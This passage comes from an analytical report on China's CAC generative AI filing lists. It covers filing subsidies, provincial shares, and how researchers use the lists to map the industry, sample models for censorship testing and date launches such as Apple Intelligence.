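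Foreign companies have since joined the filed list. Mercedes-Benz's virtual assistant was the first foreign company's model to complete filing in Beijing, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). The carmaker's Chinese sales company filed it, but the assistant uses Skylark, a model from ByteDance's Douyin, so a foreign provider does not necessarily mean a foreign model. Tesla followed in April 2026 and Apple Intelligence in July.

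### Local rewards for filing

Cities and districts may influence the geographic pattern by paying companies to file. Qian found rewards of up to 5 million yuan per filing, which could affect where a company files as well as whether it does. A group with subsidiaries in several cities can file through the subsidiary whose city offers the most, without moving any engineers.

Some AI subsidies work differently. In a notice, Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2026) offers companies vouchers for renting computing power, using other companies' models and buying training data. The model vouchers help pay for API calls, so they are more likely to increase registrations than filings.

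Officials also offer help other than cash that could raise a province's total. Beijing gives companies one-on-one guidance and says this has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). In Guangdong, a joint laboratory opened in September 2025 to lower companies' compliance costs. Companies can assess themselves before filing with the laboratory's safety-testing system, which has about a million test questions, according to 南方+.

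If rewards for filing had greatly changed the ranking of provinces, the filed list should look different from Trivium's records, which come mostly from the algorithm registry. The shares are in fact very similar:

| Place | Trivium's merged records, April 2025 | Filed services, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 28% | 26% |
| Guangdong | 20% | 18–21% |
| Shanghai | 16% | 17% |
| Zhejiang | 10% | 9–10% |

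The comparison is rough, because the dates differ and some cities may also reward algorithm registry entries. Still, it suggests that rewards have not much changed the order of the leading provinces. Qian found rewards in all five, so their effects may partly cancel out.

Rankings of cities and districts are easier to distort than rankings of provinces. Shanghai's Xuhui district, for example, sets its own reward, and a company can register in a neighbouring district more easily than in another province. Readers should therefore check a local jump in filings against the dates and terms of local rewards before treating it as growth in the AI industry.

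## Using the lists to study China's AI models

Researchers and journalists have used the CAC's lists to describe China's AI industry, look for promising companies, choose models to test and anticipate launches. Each entry contains so little information that the usefulness of the lists for this work depends mostly on what they add from other sources.

### Mapping the ecosystem

Qian analysed more than 6,000 records, up to November 2025, in two datasets: one of generative AI services, which shows who develops and deploys models, and one of deep synthesis algorithms, which shows what the leading developers use them for. The CAC's filings and registrations totalled 917 on 1 November 2025 and 1,183 at the end of the year, so at least 4,800 of the records must be for deep synthesis. Qian's findings about who builds models therefore rest on roughly a thousand records.

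Private companies have led both development and deployment every year since 2023. The most active state-owned companies had far fewer models: 7 for the IT group Inspur, 5 for China Telecom and 3 for China Mobile. Universities and government bodies mostly built specialised models, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineering. State institutions that deployed existing models mainly used them for chatbots, including five medical assistants at public hospitals and seven customer service assistants at state-controlled banks.

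Qian argues that this contradicts the common picture of a centrally directed race with the United States towards artificial general intelligence. Private companies do most of the work. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI concentrate on large text models, but most leading developers offer a range of commercial products. Local governments use subsidies to compete for AI companies. Qian calls the result a hybrid of planning and markets.

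The ownership finding is the strongest part of the argument. If the central government were building the industry mainly through state companies, more of them should appear in the records. A narrow definition of state affiliation doesn't seem to explain the result, since Qian discusses Great Wall Motors, in which the state holds only about 8%, among the state-affiliated deployers.

A private company can still follow a government plan. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes central plans to spread AI through every sector, supported by a national computing network, domestic chip design and data centres. The lists cover generative AI services, not data centres or chip design, so they leave out this part of the state's role. Local subsidies don't rule out central direction either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an earlier period of rapid AI development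 in which central and local governments both mobilised ministries and technology companies. Cities that compete for AI companies may be carrying out national policy in their own way.

The variety of products is weaker evidence, because counts of entries don't show where companies put their money and computing power. Suppose a company spends 90% of its computing budget on one general-purpose model and the rest on nine shopping tools. If it files each separately, nine of its ten entries will be for specialised products. Improving the general-purpose model won't add an entry, however much the company spends on it. Qian acknowledges that leading developers filed fewer new models in 2025 while they concentrated on improving existing ones, a pattern that a race to build the most capable model could produce.

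The counts show that private companies provide most of China's public generative AI services. To find out how far the central government directs these companies, a researcher would need evidence on funding, access to computing power and government contracts.

### Finding companies early

It is doubtful that anyone could have used the lists to spot DeepSeek before its success in January 2025. That success nonetheless made the lists look like a place to find the next surprise, as the title of Trivium's study suggests. Xinhua names DeepSeek among the services filed by the end of March 2025. It was probably listed before R1 came out, since Qian finds that most leading start-ups entered the filing system in mid-to-late 2024, when the list had no more than 302 entries.

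DeepSeek's entry would have looked much like one for a shopping assistant, because the fields don't cover a model's performance, the company's researchers or its computing power.

Outside information could have shortened the search. Ito and Takaguchi (2024), in *中国における大規模言語モデルの革新と検閲*, sorted the 117 models filed by the end of March 2024 by type of company. Of these, 51 came from internet and IT companies, 31 from AI specialists, 3 from research institutions and 32 from other businesses. Of the 31 from AI specialists, 19 came from start-ups founded in 2020 or later. An analyst could have read the technical reports and test results for those 19 models in a few weeks, and repeated this with each update.

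Simpler filters, such as location or filing date, would have favoured other companies over DeepSeek. Only 7 of the 117 models were in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, compared with 51 in Beijing. Ranking by filing date would have put Z.ai and MiniMax ahead of DeepSeek, because they filed nearly a year before other start-ups. Filing early may still be a useful signal. Qian sees their early filings as a sign of technical readiness and skill in dealing with regulators, and both companies have since listed their shares in Hong Kong.

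One famous success is also a poor test of the method. A fairer test would be to check how many of the start-ups on the August 2024 list later produced a leading model. Until someone does that, the lists are best used to find unfamiliar names, and researchers need other evidence to decide which ones deserve attention.

### Drawing a sample

Ito, of the University of Tokyo, and Takaguchi, a journalist, used the list only as background for their study of how Chinese models avoid sensitive questions, although it seems a natural starting point for testing the AI services that people in China use. Ito and Takaguchi credit the list to the industry ministry, but the CAC publishes it. They tested 12 models downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba, Baichuan and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and four were versions of Meta's Llama.

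They did not test the online services because most of the main ones required users to register under their real names, which made it difficult to ask sensitive questions repeatedly.

Ito and Takaguchi wrote 50 questions in Chinese on subjects such as senior politicians, ethnic minorities, democracy movements and the economy, and put each question to each model three times. They discarded 161 empty or unreadable answers, which left 1,639. They counted an answer as avoidance if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "as an AI language model". The Chinese models avoided 15.2% of the questions. Llama avoided 0.16%, which works out to one answer.

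The difference is large, but the 15.2% comes from three Chinese developers and is not an estimate for all 117 listed models. It may also be too low for the public services built on the same models, because companies add filters that a downloaded model doesn't include. Ito and Takaguchi describe a system at the security company 360 that checked both the user's question and the model's answer for sensitive words, and ended the conversation if it found any.

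To get results for the filed services as a group, a researcher could draw a random sample from a dated copy of the list. A sample of 100 from a list of 1,245 entries has only an 8% chance of including any particular service, such as DeepSeek. A study of what most users encounter should therefore include the most popular services and sample only from the rest.

More than half of the 201 models Beijing counted were fine-tuned from models already filed, so several services may give similar answers because they share a base model. The base model is worth recording wherever the company discloses it. Some services will have closed or will accept only business customers, so the study should report how many it could not test.

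The list has gaps too. Ito and Takaguchi could not find WuDao, a large model, or MedPad, a diagnostic aid for doctors, among the 117. But Huawei had filed even though it sold its models only to businesses. Whether a service that is not clearly public appears on the list may therefore depend on how cautious the company is.

### Following a launch

There can be a gap between filing and launch, as with Apple Intelligence. Apple's Shanghai company completed the filing on 8 July 2026, according to China.org.cn's *Apple Intelligence ofrecerá servicios de IA para móviles en China* (2026). A week later, the service appeared on the CAC's special list of phone services. The technology analyst Liu Dingding cautioned at the time that filing did not mean an immediate launch.

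Apple still needed permission from another part of the government, the industry ministry. In October, the ministry gave it network access permits to add Alibaba's Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang models to iPhones, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). By 2 December, 21 weeks after the filing and four weeks after the first test version, Apple had not yet released the features to the public but planned to do so later that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

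For a new service that needs filing, the date its filing was completed is the earliest date it could lawfully launch to the public. The launch may come later, because the company may still need other permits and has to finish the product. Filing does not oblige the company to launch or set a deadline for doing so.

An entry doesn't show which functions will be available either. The December release leaves out Apple's image generator (Image Playground) and the new version of its assistant (Siri AI). Extending a filing to new devices also doesn't settle when those devices will get the service. The Shanghai regulator added tablets and laptops on 9 November, but EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026) reported that Apple had still not announced a launch date for them. In December, MacDailyNews still described iPads and Macs as waiting for regulatory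 approval. MacDailyNews may have missed the November notice, or Apple may need further permits, as it did for phones.

For Chinese phone makers, the same list can give the opposite impression, that their AI arrived later than it did. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) says this was the first time the CAC had cleared models made specifically for smartphones. But ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu* reports that Huawei, Xiaomi and Oppo already offered generative AI on their phones. In December 2024, CGTN (2024) linked the assistants on Xiaomi, Oppo and Honor phones to services already filed. Those assistants may have run partly on the companies' servers, under earlier filings. Using the July 2026 list to date the arrival of AI on Xiaomi's phones would give a date at least a year and a half too late.

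Reports on the list also differ in whether they name brands or companies. Caixin names Nubia as one of the phone makers, while MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) names ZTE, the company behind the Nubia brand.

### What the lists leave out

The lists' most serious omission for anyone studying technical progress is new versions of models already filed. Qian names ten models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI released in 2025, all under three entries. Xinhua's *China's AI firms roll out DeepSeek rivals in open-source drive* (2025) describes a series of major updates in July 2025 alone. Updates to models already on the list would not normally have added an entry.

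The lists also omit failed and pending applications, so nobody can calculate a pass rate from them. They exclude most AI that the mainland public can't use, including internal tools, military systems and services offered only abroad. A bank could automate much of its office work without appearing on the lists, but it might need an entry for a customer chatbot. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may focus on business customers, or launch overseas first while they wait for a filing decision in China. The lists would then miss some products when they are newest.

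The lists also do not measure capability, safety or use. They contain no benchmark scores or user numbers, and a chatbot with millions of users counts the same as one that answers questions about a single city's housing fund. Even if officials tested a service before accepting its filing, the entry does not show how often the service makes mistakes or how easily someone could misuse it.

These gaps make it hard to say what share of all Chinese models is on the list. The May 2024 estimate of 305 models is out of date, because the filed total alone is now four times as large. Such estimates were uncertain even then. Ito and Takaguchi cite press reports of 300 models in October 2023 and note that the counting method was unclear. If both figures were accurate counts of the same thing, China gained only five models in seven months, which is hard to believe because the number of filed services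 nearly doubled in the first three months of 2024.

A useful estimate for 2026 would have to count services offered to the public in mainland China and group all versions of a model together, as the list does. Dividing 1,245 by the number of Chinese models on Hugging Face would not work, because Hugging Face has separate pages for different versions and sizes of one model.

### Checks for a claim that cites a list total

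Trivium's total of 3,739 records is easy to misread because most of them come from the algorithm registry, which allows filing after launch. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* presents them as a comprehensive registry of generative AI tools that must register before launch.

A few questions will catch most errors of this kind:

1. **Which record is it?** The number may refer to filed services, registered applications, the algorithm registry or a mixture.
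2. **What period does it cover?** A cumulative total needs an end date, and an increase needs a start date as well.
3. **What is the unit?** Entries are not companies or model versions.
4. **What is the total compared with?** A share is meaningful only if both numbers count the same kind of thing at about the same date.
5. **Is the date a launch date?** The public may have to wait months after a filing, or may already have been using an earlier version.
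6. **Does the conclusion need other evidence?** More entries do not by themselves mean better models, more users or more investment.
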